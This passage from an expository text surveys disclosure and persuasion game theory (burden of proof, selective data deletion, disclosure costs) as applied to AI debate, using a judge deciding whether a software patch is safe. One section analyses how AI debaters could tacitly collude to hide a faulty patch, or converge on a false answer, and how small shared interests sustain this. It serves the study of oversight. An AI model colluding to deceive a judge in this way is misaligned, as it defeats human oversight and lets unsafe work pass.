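In that example, the judge must know what the claimant wants in order to choose the worst conclusion. Lipman and Seppi's more general rule does not require this. Each advocate in turn claims a state and supports the claim with evidence. The judge accepts a properly supported claim until a later speaker refutes it and supports another. The verdict is the claim the judge accepts after the last speaker. Lipman calls such rules "believe unless refuted".

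In an example with three states, a program has one bug, which is in module A, B or C. Alice most wants the judge to blame A, then B, then C, while Bob has the opposite ranking. Both know where the bug is. Each can show one log, which can clear one module that does not contain the bug but cannot by itself prove where the bug is. Alice speaks before Bob.

- If the bug is in A, Alice names A and shows a log that clears B or C. No log can clear A, so her claim stands.
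- If the bug is in B, Alice might falsely name A. The only log that supports her is one that clears C. Bob replies with a log that clears A, and only B is left. Naming B truthfully gets Alice the same verdict.
- If the bug is in C, Alice can falsely name A while clearing B, or falsely name B while clearing A. In either case Bob clears the module she named, and only C is left.

The judge finds the bug every time without knowing which verdict each advocate prefers. This works only because Alice must support her claim. If the bug were in B and she could name A without showing anything, Bob could clear A and falsely name C, and nobody would be left to correct him.

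Sometimes evidence cannot refute a false claim. Receipts can prove that a company earned at least 3 million, but they cannot prove that it earned no more. If the true figure is 3 million, nobody can refute a claim of 4 million. The rule therefore places a burden of proof on anyone who claims a state, requiring them to show evidence that would not exist in any state where strictly less evidence was available. A claim of 4 million then fails because there are no receipts for that amount. A claim of 2 million fails once somebody produces receipts for 3 million.

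Lipman and Seppi require the evidence to satisfy a condition called refutability. M(s) is the set of evidence available in state s, and B(s) is the part of M(s) that meets the burden of proof for s. Refutability requires that, for any two different states s and s′, B(s) include something that is not in M(s′), unless M(s) is strictly contained in M(s′). This means that anyone who wants to replace a false claim with the truth can do so with a single piece of evidence, unless the burden of proof already blocks the false claim. Two states with the same evidence violate the condition because no evidence can distinguish them.

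For any two conclusions the judge might reach, one advocate must prefer the first and another must prefer the second. The judge does not need to know which advocate prefers which conclusion.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the true state is s but the judge ends up believing something else. Some advocate prefers s to that conclusion. When that advocate spoke, the judge had provisionally accepted some claim. If that claim was s, nobody could have refuted it afterwards. If it was false, refutability let the advocate disprove it and establish s with the same piece of evidence. Nobody could then have refuted s, so the advocate could have done better, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

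A burden of proof might also have helped in Irving and colleagues' debates about handwritten digits, where debaters could show bright pixels but not the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8. A judge could have required anyone claiming an 8 to show a bright pixel in that spot.

### Speaking at the same time

The refutation rule relies on one advocate hearing the other's claim before replying. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, consider both simultaneous and sequential speech, and the three modules illustrate one difference between them. Suppose the bug is in A and both advocates must submit their claims and logs at the same time. Alice names A, Bob names C, and both happen to submit logs that clear B. Neither log refutes either claim, and the judge could have seen the same submissions if the bug were in C. If Bob had spoken second, he would have needed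 a log clearing A to refute Alice's claim, and no such log exists.

A judge who knows the advocates' rankings can still find the bug. Alice least wants the judge to blame C, so she clears C whenever she can. Bob clears A whenever he can. The judge blames C if Alice doesn't clear it, A if Bob doesn't clear it, and B if they clear both. Neither advocate can gain by behaving differently. Unlike the refutation rule, this approach requires the judge to know which way each advocate leans and to draw inferences from missing evidence.

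A face-value judge, who only crosses off the cleared modules, does worse. Suppose Alice gains 2 points if the judge blames A, 1 for B and 0 for C, Bob loses whatever she gains, and the judge divides its belief equally between the remaining suspects. When the bug is in A, Bob wants to show the same log as Alice so that a second suspect remains, while Alice wants to show a different one. In equilibrium, both then choose at random, and the judge is left with two suspects five times out of nine. Opposed interests do not ensure that a face-value judge finds the bug here, because neither advocate can show all the evidence alone.

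### What a single advocate would have to prove

A second advocate reduces how much evidence each one needs. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, by Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), provides a way to measure the difference. They study parties who each have private information and can prove some facts about it. For each party, they draw an arrow from one possible state of its information to another if a party in the first state would like others to believe it was in the second. A skeptical listener considers the states consistent with the evidence and assumes the party is in one that none of the others points to. Such a state always exists if the arrows never form a loop.

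When there are no loops, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the party has, for each state, a distinct message that it could not send from any other state in which it would like to imitate that one. The party need not be able to prove its exact state. In the basic patch example, where a higher report is always better for the supporter, the supporter only needs to be able to prove that the report is at least as high as it really is.

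Alice could not meet this requirement on her own if she could show only one log. If the bug is in A, she can clear either B or C, but she could also clear B if the bug were in C, or C if it were in B. She would want the judge to blame A in those cases too, so neither log is convincing. With two logs, she could prove that the bug is in A by clearing both B and C. If it were in B, she could clear C but not B, and a skeptical judge would blame B. Adding Bob therefore has the same effect as letting Alice show a second log.

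Hagenbach and colleagues also show how hard it can be for a judge to learn the facts from a lone advocate whose bias is unknown. In one of their examples, a judge chooses between two policies or keeps the status quo. The judge gains 1 for the right policy and loses 1 for the wrong one. The advocate gains 1 if its favourite policy wins and loses 1 if the other does, but the judge does not know which policy it favours. The advocate reveals everything in equilibrium only if the judge can credibly threaten to keep the status quo if the advocate stays silent. For this threat to work, the judge must like the status quo at least as much as a random choice between the policies, and the advocate must dislike it even more than losing. With two opposed advocates under the refutation rule, the judge does not need this threat.

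### When rivalry reduces what the judge learns

In Bayesian persuasion, where senders commit to their tests in advance, competition can leave people less informed than collusion would. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each make a drug with a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug would work for each patient or reveal nothing.

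If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent, because some of the cautious patients now buy. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20 percent while its silent rival sells to 40 percent, because patients who learn that its drug won't work for them go to the rival. The companies would both reveal if they colluded, but when they compete, each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing.

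The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then gain by revealing the truth about the other, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition never leaves the judge less informed than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can unilaterally produce any feasible outcome that is more informative. Debaters who can present evidence only about their own answers do not meet this condition, so a debate format should let them attack each other's answers too.

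The guarantee falls short of full disclosure, because senders who collude might choose to reveal nothing. It also requires senders to act simultaneously. When they take turns, a sender may withhold something it would like the judge to know because revealing it would provoke further revelations. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can bury useful information under useless messages, an assumption that matters for any judge with limited time.

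Results are stronger when the advocates are directly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that most zero-sum preferences lead to full revelation when senders choose their tests in advance. But the patch payoffs are an exception, because no choice of test helps an advocate whose payoff is proportional to the judge's belief. Once the advocates know what the report contains, though, one of them nearly always has a reason to show it.

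### Competing senders in the laboratory

The two-sender version of Sheth's experiment tested a weaker kind of competition than the one in Milgrom and Roberts's proof, because each sender could reveal only its own number, not the other's. The receiver's preferred sender had a 75 percent chance of being selected for payment, and a sender not selected earned nothing.

Competition reduced the share of numbers that senders hid from 42 to 35 percent. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62, so receivers should have lowered their guesses about blanks. But their average guess fell only from 2.29 to 2.23, and their overestimate of hidden numbers grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Receivers' guesses about a blank were about the same whether or not the other sender had revealed a number, although Sheth had expected a revealed number to make them more suspicious of the blank.

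Even so, when one sender revealed a 2 and the other left a blank, receivers preferred the sender who had revealed the 2 about 95 percent of the time. This helps explain why senders with a competitor revealed their 2s much more often than senders without one, even though hiding a 2 looked slightly better in both versions of the experiment. Senders expected receivers to guess about 2.2 after a blank, so a sender with a 2 could expect a slightly higher guess by hiding it.

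Receivers earned more with two senders partly because they could favour the one who disclosed. When Sheth removed that advantage by averaging the payoffs from both senders' numbers, the gain was only marginally significant. In Penczynski and Zhang's auction experiment, competition also increased disclosure, but buyers were no better off. The laboratory evidence that competition increases disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people better off when they still misread silence.

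### Whether AI advocates are really opposed

The developers of an AI debate can make its rewards zero-sum, but they cannot be sure that the systems pursue only those rewards. Suppose the winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and both gain g points whenever a faulty patch is deployed. An opponent with a report that exposes the fault gets 1 point by showing it and g − 1 points by hiding it. In a single debate, it hides the report only if g is greater than 2.

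Coordination becomes easier if the systems face each other repeatedly. Suppose every debate concerns a faulty patch, the systems are randomly assigned sides, and they agree always to hide the fault. Their wins and losses cancel out, so each averages g points per debate. A system that breaks the agreement gets 1 point in that debate but averages nothing in later ones. If each debate matters 90 percent as much to the systems as the one before, the agreement can hold with g as low as 0.2, and at 99 percent, with g as low as 0.02. A small shared interest can therefore outweigh a much larger reward for winning, provided future debates matter enough to the systems and each can detect when the other has broken the agreement.

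AI systems may also settle on the same false answer without arranging to. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models systems that name their answers one after another. If they all name the same answer, the human must accept it. Otherwise, each system presents evidence for its own answer, and the human ignores how that evidence was selected. Each system mainly wants the human to choose it, but also cares very slightly about whether the human is right. The systems that back the winning answer have equal chances of being chosen.

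When there are two possible answers, the result can depend on whether the number of systems is odd or even. Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to support but the systems slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Then an even number of systems will all name the true answer, and an odd number will all name the false one. If the true answer is slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the human to be right, the results reverse.

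When there are two systems and the true answer is harder to support, a system that names the truth will lose the debate if the other names the falsehood. Both therefore name the falsehood and share the chance of being chosen. With an odd number of systems, one answer always has more systems presenting evidence for it. Each system tries to join the side that will win, and the systems' slight preference about the human's success decides which side that is.

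In this model, systems can find evidence for any answer, and the human simply adds it up. No piece of evidence can refute a false claim, so the main protection in Lipman and Seppi's rule is missing. Assigning the systems opposite answers would prevent unanimity, but with two systems the false answer would still win if it were easier to support.

Developers could also use two copies of the same model as the advocates, which would make it more likely that both know the same facts. An opponent that knows everything the supporter knows can expose any fault the supporter is hiding, but not one that both have overlooked.

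Suppose the supporter and the opponent each overlook 20 percent of faults. If they are copies that overlook the same faults, 20 percent escape the judge because neither system noticed them. If their oversights are independent, the opponent still misses 20 percent, but the supporter knows about most of these (16 percent of all faults) and has a reason to hide them. If it does hide them, replacing one copy with a different model turns many shared oversights into successful concealment without reducing the total that escapes the judge.

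Adding a second opponent would help if it missed different faults. If the two opponents missed faults independently, only 4 percent of faults would escape both. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, 12 percent would escape, and if the opponents were copies of each other, 20 percent would, the same as with one opponent.

The judge therefore has to interpret an unrefuted claim in light of what the opponent is likely to know. If half of all patches are faulty and the opponent misses 20 percent of the faulty ones, a patch that draws no objection still has a 17 percent chance of being faulty. A judge who treated two copies of the opponent as independent would put that chance at about 4 percent.

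## Advocates who may have nothing to show

A skeptical judge can force an advocate to disclose evidence only if the judge is sure the advocate has some. In practice, an advocate may have no evidence, perhaps because nobody ran the test, and it usually cannot prove this. Dye introduced this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), where investors do not know whether a company's managers have any news.

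### Bad reports among honest silences

Suppose the supporter of the software patch has a report with probability p. The judge knows p but not whether a report exists. As before, the supporter shows a report only if it is better than the judge's nondisclosure belief, so it shows reports above some threshold t and hides those below it.

A silent supporter is then in one of two positions. With probability 1 − p it has no report, and the patch is as likely to be safe as not. With probability pt it is hiding a report, and the hidden reports average t/2. The nondisclosure belief b is the weighted average of the two:

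b = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A supporter whose report is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it. Showing it gives t and hiding it gives b, so in equilibrium the nondisclosure belief equals the threshold. Putting t in place of b and multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.75, the threshold is 1/3. Out of 100 supporters, 25 have no report and another 25 hide a report below 1/3. Patches in the first group are safe half the time and those in the second group one time in six, so the average over the 50 silent supporters is 1/3, as the equilibrium requires.

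The unraveling argument still applies, but it soon stops lowering the judge's estimate. If the judge first reads silence as 0.5, supporters hide every report below 0.5, so the judge lowers the estimate to 0.35. The next correction lowers it to about 0.334, and later ones hardly change it, because the supporters who have no report keep up the average among those who stay silent.

The same reasoning shows that there is only one equilibrium. Raising the threshold adds reports worth exactly t to the silent group, which lowers the group's average while t is below it and raises the average once t is above it. The average is therefore lowest at the one point where it equals t. That point is the equilibrium, so the judge interprets silence there as skeptically as any threshold could justify.

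A small doubt about whether the report exists lets the supporter hide a surprising number of bad reports. At p = 0.96 the threshold is 1/6, so the supporter hides one report in six. At p = 0.99 it hides one in eleven, and p has to reach about 0.9999 before it hides only one in a hundred.

This hurts supporters who have nothing to hide. When p is 0.75, the judge gives their patches a 1/3 chance of being safe, although half of them are. Supporters who hide reports benefit by the same amount, because the judge also gives their patches a 1/3 chance, although only one in six is safe.

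How to read silence also depends on how informative the reports are. If every report settled whether the patch was safe, with s equal to either 0 or 1, a supporter would hide only proof that it was unsafe. With p still at 0.75, the patch would have a 20 percent chance of being safe after silence, instead of 33 percent, because the hidden evidence would be worse.

### A second advocate with separate evidence

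We now add an opponent of the patch, who may hold a report from a separate test. The two reports are independent given whether the patch is safe. If the opponent were the only advocate and held a report with probability 0.75, it would mirror the supporter by showing reports below 2/3, and the judge would treat its silence as a report of 2/3.

Kartik and colleagues prove that, when showing and withholding evidence are both free, an advocate with a rival discloses exactly the reports that it would disclose alone.

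The judge starts from even odds, adjusts them for the supporter's message, and then multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on the opponent's message. This factor is the same whether the supporter shows its report or stays silent, so whichever choice gives the supporter higher odds without the opponent's message also gives it higher odds with it. The supporter can therefore ignore the opponent and show any report above the nondisclosure belief, as it did before.

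This result holds for any number of advocates on either side. Payoffs need not be proportional to the judge's belief, as long as the supporter always strictly prefers a higher belief and the opponent a lower one. The judge gains from the second advocate because it receives another message, while the first advocate's message is as informative as before. Costs of disclosure or concealment change these conclusions.

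A shared report does too. Suppose there is only one report, which the supporter holds with probability 0.96 and the opponent, independently, with probability 0.75. If the opponent shows the report, the supporter's choice makes no difference, so the supporter compares its report with the judge's belief after both stay silent. The opponent makes the same comparison. That belief is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the supporter shows reports above 2/7 and the opponent shows reports below it.

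Alone, the supporter would have shown any report above 1/6, and the opponent any report below 2/3. Each now discloses less, and Kartik and colleagues prove that this always happens when opposed advocates may hold the same report and messages are free. Each can hide more because the judge partly blames the other side when no report appears. Even so, the judge sees the report 90 percent of the time, up from 80 percent with the supporter alone.

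### The burden of proof

When both advocates stay silent, the judge can still learn from their silence. In the case of separate reports, with p = 0.96 for the supporter and p = 0.75 for the opponent, the supporter's silence alone would lower the judge's belief that the patch is safe to 1/6, or odds of 0.2. The opponent's silence alone would raise it to 2/3, or odds of 2. Because the judge started from even odds, it multiplies these two odds and gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or a belief of about 0.29.

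Both advocates would be silent on about 40 of every 900 safe patches and about 100 of every 900 unsafe ones. When neither has anything to show, the patch is therefore safe in about 40 cases out of 140.

When both sides stay silent, the side that was more likely to hold evidence loses, because its silence is harder to excuse. In general, the odds of safety after mutual silence are √(1 − p) for the supporter divided by √(1 − p) for the opponent, where p is each side's probability of holding a report. If the two probabilities are equal, the judge's belief stays at 1/2. Swapping the probabilities in the example raises the belief to about 0.71. The same formula gives the 2/7 in the case of the shared report.

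In legal terms, the supporter bears the burden of proof. Bayes' rule places the burden here on the better-informed side, whereas Lipman and Seppi's refutation rule placed it on whoever made a claim. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know, so the unraveling argument fails. In one class of equilibria, the arbitrator can follow a simple decision rule that depends on how precise each party's information is likely to be.

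Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who hears the two sides make their cases. Shin finds that hearing the two sides is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive.

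In the shared report example, the advocates have a 96 percent and a 75 percent chance of holding the report, an average of 85.5 percent. A judge who searched for the report with that average chance of finding it would learn nothing from failing. A judge who hears the advocates sees the report 90 percent of the time, and moves to a belief of 2/7 when it does not appear. Measured against what the report would have shown, the average squared error of this judge's belief is about 44 percent lower than that of the judge who searches.

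If both advocates had a 0.855 chance of holding the report, this advantage would disappear. Mutual silence would leave the judge at 1/2, and the judge would see the report exactly as often as it would by searching for it. The gain in the example comes from one advocate being much better informed than the other. This fits Shin's 1996 working paper of the same title, which attributes the adversarial procedure's superiority to increasing marginal returns when an interested party becomes better informed. An arbitrator's own information does not have increasing returns.

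### When to be more skeptical

In the patch example, raising p makes the judge more skeptical of silence. The meaning of "expecting more evidence" is less clear when an advocate may hold many kinds of evidence, as when a prosecutor might have DNA, witnesses, both or neither. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defines it based on which files an advocate could pass off as other files by leaving evidence out.

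An advocate can turn a fuller file into a thinner one by withholding evidence. One judge expects more evidence than another if, for every such pair of files, the first judge considers the fuller file at least as likely relative to the thinner one as the second judge does. The definition does not restrict how the judges compare two files when neither can be turned into the other by withholding evidence, so they may disagree in any way about whether DNA is more common than testimony.

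Rappoport proves that, of two judges, the one who expects more evidence never gives an advocate a better response than the other and may give a worse one. This holds for partial disclosures as well as silence, for every file the advocate might actually have, and for any preferences the judge might have, within broad limits. If both judges consider the same files possible, the converse also holds, so a judge who treats the advocate at least as badly as the other in all these cases must expect more evidence in Rappoport's sense. Disclosure games can have several equilibria, so Rappoport compares the ones that are best for each judge.

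Rappoport connects the result with the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic investigators. In a 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor choosing a jury should therefore prefer people who expect little evidence to be available. An advocate also benefits from appearing poorly informed, whatever it knows.

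A judge does not necessarily become more skeptical by expecting an advocate to have more evidence on average. Suppose an advocate may have no results, only a preliminary result, or both a preliminary and a final result. The chance that the patch is safe is 0.5 with no results, 0.1 with only a preliminary result, and 0.9 with both. The second figure is low because tests that start badly tend to be abandoned. Advocates with both results show them, and those with only a preliminary result stay silent.

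- A judge who gives the three cases probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent reads silence as 0.30.
- A judge who gives them probabilities of 40, 10 and 50 percent expects more results on average but reads silence as 0.42.

The second judge is less skeptical because an advocate would show the extra evidence this judge expects. It thinks an advocate is less likely to be hiding a lone preliminary result, so Rappoport's condition fails for that pair of files.

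A reputation for honesty, like a reputation for having less evidence, makes a judge less suspicious of silence. Suppose that half of all advocates always show any report they hold and the rest are strategic. With p at 0.75, the judge's estimate after silence is then about 0.39 instead of 0.33, because fewer silent advocates are hiding something. This trust benefits strategic advocates most. Rappoport shows that, whatever the structure of the evidence, a strategic advocate does at least as well when the judge thinks it more likely to be honest.

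### Dropping observations from a large dataset

An advocate with thousands of test results can delete some so that the rest form a favourable pattern, instead of just showing or hiding a whole report. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies this problem for datasets so large that chance hardly affects the proportions in them. The judge can verify that each observation is real but does not know how many the advocate began with.

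Gao finds that advocates use what she calls an imitation strategy. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, every dataset the advocate shows has the same proportions that a complete dataset would have in some state of the world. An advocate in a bad state deletes observations until its data look like the complete data of a better state.

Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, considers a product designer who wants to convince a chief executive that an innovation is good. The designer's evidence consists of records of how users responded to an advertisement. Good and poor innovations are equally likely at the outset. In round numbers, suppose the designer holds at most 30,000 records, 15,000 is the most likely number, and the probability falls steadily to zero on either side. A designer with a poor innovation and 18,000 records can then imitate a designer with a good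 one as follows.

| User's response | Share if good | Share if poor | Records held | Records shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not click | 50% | 65% | 11,700 | 6,000 |
| Clicks but does not buy | 20% | 15% | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| Clicks and buys | 30% | 20% | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 18,000 | 12,000 |

Purchases are the limiting factor. They are one and a half times as common for a good innovation, so a designer with a poor one needs one and a half times as many records to produce the same display. The two designers differ only in how many records they need, because the 12,000 records shown have exactly the right proportions and no test for selective deletion would find anything wrong with them.

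The executive can still learn from the size of the dataset. A display of 12,000 records comes either from a good innovation with 12,000 records or from a poor one with 18,000, and those two sizes are equally likely. But if the innovation is poor, each range of 1,000 displayed records corresponds to a range of 1,500 original records. The odds that the innovation is good are therefore 1 to 1.5, so the executive assigns a 40 percent probability to its being good.

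The same calculation gives 31 percent for any display of up to 10,000 records, 57 percent for 15,000 and 73 percent for 18,000. With 20,000 or more, the executive is certain that the innovation is good, because even 30,000 records from a poor one could not contain enough purchases. A judge who took the evidence at face value would be certain after any of these displays.

Designers with good innovations and little data suffer. They show everything they have, but if a designer has fewer than 10,000 records, the executive is still left with a belief of 31 percent. Designers with poor innovations and a lot of data gain the most. If the executive knew how many records the designer held, they would notice any deletion, and the truth would come out as in ordinary unraveling.

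Gao also shows that the only outcome in such a dataset that matters to the judge is the one that best separates a good innovation from a poor one. The executive would learn just as much if the records grouped users who ignored the advertisement with those who clicked without buying.

That changes when there are more states to tell apart. In another version of the example, a third kind of innovation attracts many clicks but only a moderate number of purchases. The executive then needs click data too, because clicks are the hardest data for the designer of a poor innovation to supply when imitating this third kind. An advocate can also do best by showing a moderate number of observations of some outcome, so no single outcome counts simply as good or bad news.

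Some advocates are less free to delete evidence. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can hide when trading began and cut off the early part of the record, but cannot remove bad weeks from the middle. However long a record investors see, they can never rule out an earlier run of losses, so they always remain somewhat skeptical.

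Jiang finds that managers sometimes leave early losses in the record, even when cutting them would make the rest look better. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more losses than gains would prefer to show everything. In equilibrium, managers with poor records use several different displays, some of which include losses they could have removed, and investors respond to these displays as they do to the one that looks best. Some unfavourable data is therefore not a reliable sign that an advocate has shown everything.

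### Advocates who choose what to find out

So far, the judge has been unsure what evidence an advocate happened to receive. Many advocates instead choose what to investigate, and do so in private. Escudé studies an advocate who can freely gather any evidence about a yes-or-no question, while the judge sees neither the investigation nor its result. Under a fairly mild condition, the judge still learns everything the advocate discovered.

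In Escudé's main example, the prior probability of the favourable state is 1/4. The advocate gets 0 points if the judge's final belief is below 0.4, 1 point if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 points if it is 0.8 or more. The advocate can either stay silent or show its only certificate, which proves that its own investigation puts the probability at 0.5 or higher.

If the judge could watch the investigation, the advocate would choose one that ends at either 0 or 0.8. It would reach 0.8 about 31 percent of the time and earn 0.94 points on average. This plan fails when the investigation is private. If the judge read the certificate as 0.8, the advocate could, without the judge noticing, run a less demanding investigation that ended at either 0 or 0.5 and qualify for the same certificate half the time.

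The judge can foresee this and reads the certificate as 0.5, the lowest value it allows. The advocate then has no reason to aim higher than 0.5, and it earns 0.5 points on average. Silence means the investigation ended at 0, since the advocate could have investigated for free and so can't plead ignorance. The judge's belief therefore always matches the advocate's, even though the certificate is vague.

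The advocate can still influence the judge because it chooses what not to find out. This freedom, like the prosecutor's choice of test, would not help an advocate whose payoff was proportional to the judge's belief.

A judge can respond by changing what counts as proof. If the advocate in the example could also obtain a certificate for 0.9 or higher, it would choose an investigation that ended at either 0 or 0.9. The judge would learn more, and the advocate's average payoff would rise to 0.83 points. If the only available certificate required certainty, the advocate would investigate until it knew the answer and then reveal it. Escudé shows that the judge learns everything when only conclusive good news is provable. Requiring certainty relies on investigation being free and able to settle the question. An advocate that can't reach certainty would have nothing to show.

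These results require that the advocate be able to prove something that improves its payoff even when the judge reads it as skeptically as possible. In the example, a certificate for 0.3 would not meet this condition, because a belief of 0.3 earns the advocate nothing. When the condition fails, there is always an equilibrium in which the advocate learns and reveals nothing, and the advocate prefers this equilibrium to any other.

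### What the judge has to know

The judge needs to know different things in each of these models. When one advocate is silent, the judge needs to know p, the advocate's bias and roughly how informative the reports are. When both are silent, it needs to know p for each side. For a large dataset, it needs to know how many observations the advocate might hold and what proportions each state would produce. When investigation is free and covert, it needs to know only the advocate's bias and the lowest value consistent with each message, not p.

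An AI system that can easily run tests is closer to Escudé's advocate, and the judge can hold its silence against it almost completely. A system that depends on logs someone else may not have kept is closer to Dye's. If the judge treated its silence the same way, the judge would penalize it for not showing evidence that may never have existed.

A judge who is wrong about p will misjudge how safe patches are. Suppose that the supporter of the patch holds a report with probability 0.96 but the judge thinks the probability is 0.75. When the supporter is silent, the judge gives the patch a 1/3 chance of being safe, so a supporter who knows this hides every report below 1/3. Patches with silent supporters are then safe only 20 percent of the time. The judge's average confidence across all patches is 0.547, when it should be 0.5. This is still much more accurate than a face-value judge, whose average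 confidence would be 0.62.

Overestimating p hurts advocates who have nothing to hide. If the judge thinks p is 0.96 when it is really 0.75, it will give a silent advocate's patch a 17 percent chance of being safe when the true chance is 36 percent. A judge who is unsure of p should therefore assume that the advocate probably holds a report only if wrongly rejecting safe patches matters much less than approving unsafe ones.

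A judge who underestimates the size of a dataset can be certain of a wrong conclusion. The executive in Gao's example believes that nobody holds more than 30,000 records, and so treats 20,000 favourable ones as proof. A designer with a poor innovation who secretly held 36,000 records could show 24,000 of them in the proportions expected from a good innovation, and the executive would be certain that the innovation was good.

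## Costs of disclosing, concealing and misreporting

The discussion so far has assumed that advocates can show or withhold evidence at no cost, but in practice either choice can have one. A company that publishes a drink's ingredients may give its recipe to competitors, and a litigant pays lawyers to sort and redact documents. An advocate that withholds evidence risks punishment if somebody finds out. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik and colleagues, who give these examples, point out that only the net cost affects the advocate's choice, so a penalty of 0.1 for withholding a report cancels a cost of 0.1 for showing it.

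Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that a disclosure cost is enough to stop unraveling, even when the judge is sure that the advocate holds evidence. In the patch example, suppose the supporter certainly has a report and pays c to show it. If the supporter hides reports below t, the judge's belief after silence is t/2. A supporter whose report is exactly t must be indifferent between showing and hiding it, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, every report below 0.2 stays hidden and the judge's belief after silence is 0.1. Showing a report of 0.19 would raise that belief by 0.09, which is less than the cost. Once c reaches 0.5, no report is worth showing.

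The supporter gains nothing on average from this spending. The judge's beliefs still average 0.5, so a supporter that pays 0.1 in 80 percent of cases has an average payoff of 0.42. It would do better if it could promise never to show a report, but it would want to break that promise whenever it had a good one.

If the supporter holds a report only with probability 0.75, it is sometimes silent because it has nothing to disclose, as in Dye's model. The belief after nondisclosure must now equal t − c, and the threshold equation becomes 3t² + (2 − 6c)t − (1 + 2c) = 0. A concealment cost enters as a negative c. The last column of the table adds an opponent with the same costs and the same chance of holding a separate report.

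| Net cost | Supporter's threshold alone | Judge's belief after the supporter's silence | Threshold with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for showing | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 for withholding | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

A disclosure cost or a concealment cost makes the judge slightly less skeptical of silence. With a disclosure cost, supporters also hide some better reports. A concealment cost leads fewer supporters to hide reports, so a larger share of the silent ones have nothing to show.

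An advocate with more at stake responds as if these costs were smaller. Doubling what the supporter gains from the judge's confidence affects its choices in the same way as halving c. A supporter with more to gain therefore shows more reports when disclosure is costly and hides more when concealment is costly.

### How one advocate's disclosure affects another's

The opponent raises the supporter's threshold under a disclosure cost and lowers it under a concealment cost. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. When one advocate discloses more, the other discloses less under a disclosure cost (economists call such choices strategic substitutes) and more under a concealment cost (strategic complements).

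The proof uses a theorem from *Information Validates the Prior*, a 2021 paper by the same three economists. If two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new evidence to move the other, on average, towards their own view. A supporter whose report is 0.44 thinks the patch has a 44 percent chance of being safe. If it stays silent, the judge puts the chance at 34 percent. If another source then revealed the truth, the judge's estimate would become either 100 or 0 percent, and the supporter would expect it to be 44 percent on average. An opponent's message reveals less than that, so the supporter expects the judge's estimate to rise only to about 36 percent on average.

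That makes silence more attractive. The value of showing the report does not change, because the judge would then agree with the supporter, who would expect the judge's view to stay the same on average. The supporter therefore hides the report of 0.44, which it would have been just willing to show if it were alone.

A concealment cost reverses the disagreement. At the threshold, the supporter's report is 0.24, but the judge's belief after silence is 0.34. The supporter therefore expects the opponent's message to lower the judge's belief, which makes silence less attractive. Without any cost, the judge and the supporter agree at the threshold, so the supporter expects no change in the judge's belief.

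This argument holds whatever the other advocate's aim. When disclosure is costly, two supporters of the patch each disclose less than they would alone, and so do two opposed advocates. Free-riding, in which each advocate leaves disclosure to the other, does not explain the pattern among opposed advocates, because neither wants the other's evidence to come out. Kartik and colleagues find the same pattern when the direction of each advocate's bias is private, so the judge does not know which way either leans. They also find that when the advocates speak in turn, a better-informed second speaker has the same effect on the first.

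The results depend on the advocates having separate evidence and on payoffs being proportional to the judge's belief. Some other payoffs reverse the results. If opposed advocates may hold the same report, a concealment cost can make each disclose more or less than it would alone.

### When an added advocate harms the judge

With a concealment cost, the judge always gains from a second advocate, who provides new evidence and also leads the first to disclose more. With a disclosure cost, the second advocate still provides new evidence but leads the first to disclose less, and Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which the judge is worse off overall.

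Reports in the example take only four values: 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If the patch is safe, a report has a 30 percent chance of being 1, a 49 percent chance of being 0.7 and a 21 percent chance of being 0.3. If the patch is unsafe, the chances are 30 percent for 0, 49 percent for 0.3 and 21 percent for 0.7. Each advocate has an 80 percent chance of holding a report of its own, and showing it lowers the advocate's payoff by 0.36. The judge aims to minimise the average squared error of its belief, which would be 0.25 if the judge learned nothing.

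When the supporter is alone, it shows reports of 0.7 and 1. Showing a 0.7 leaves it with 0.34 after the cost of disclosure, which is more than the 0.307 the judge would infer from silence. The judge's average error is 0.1864.

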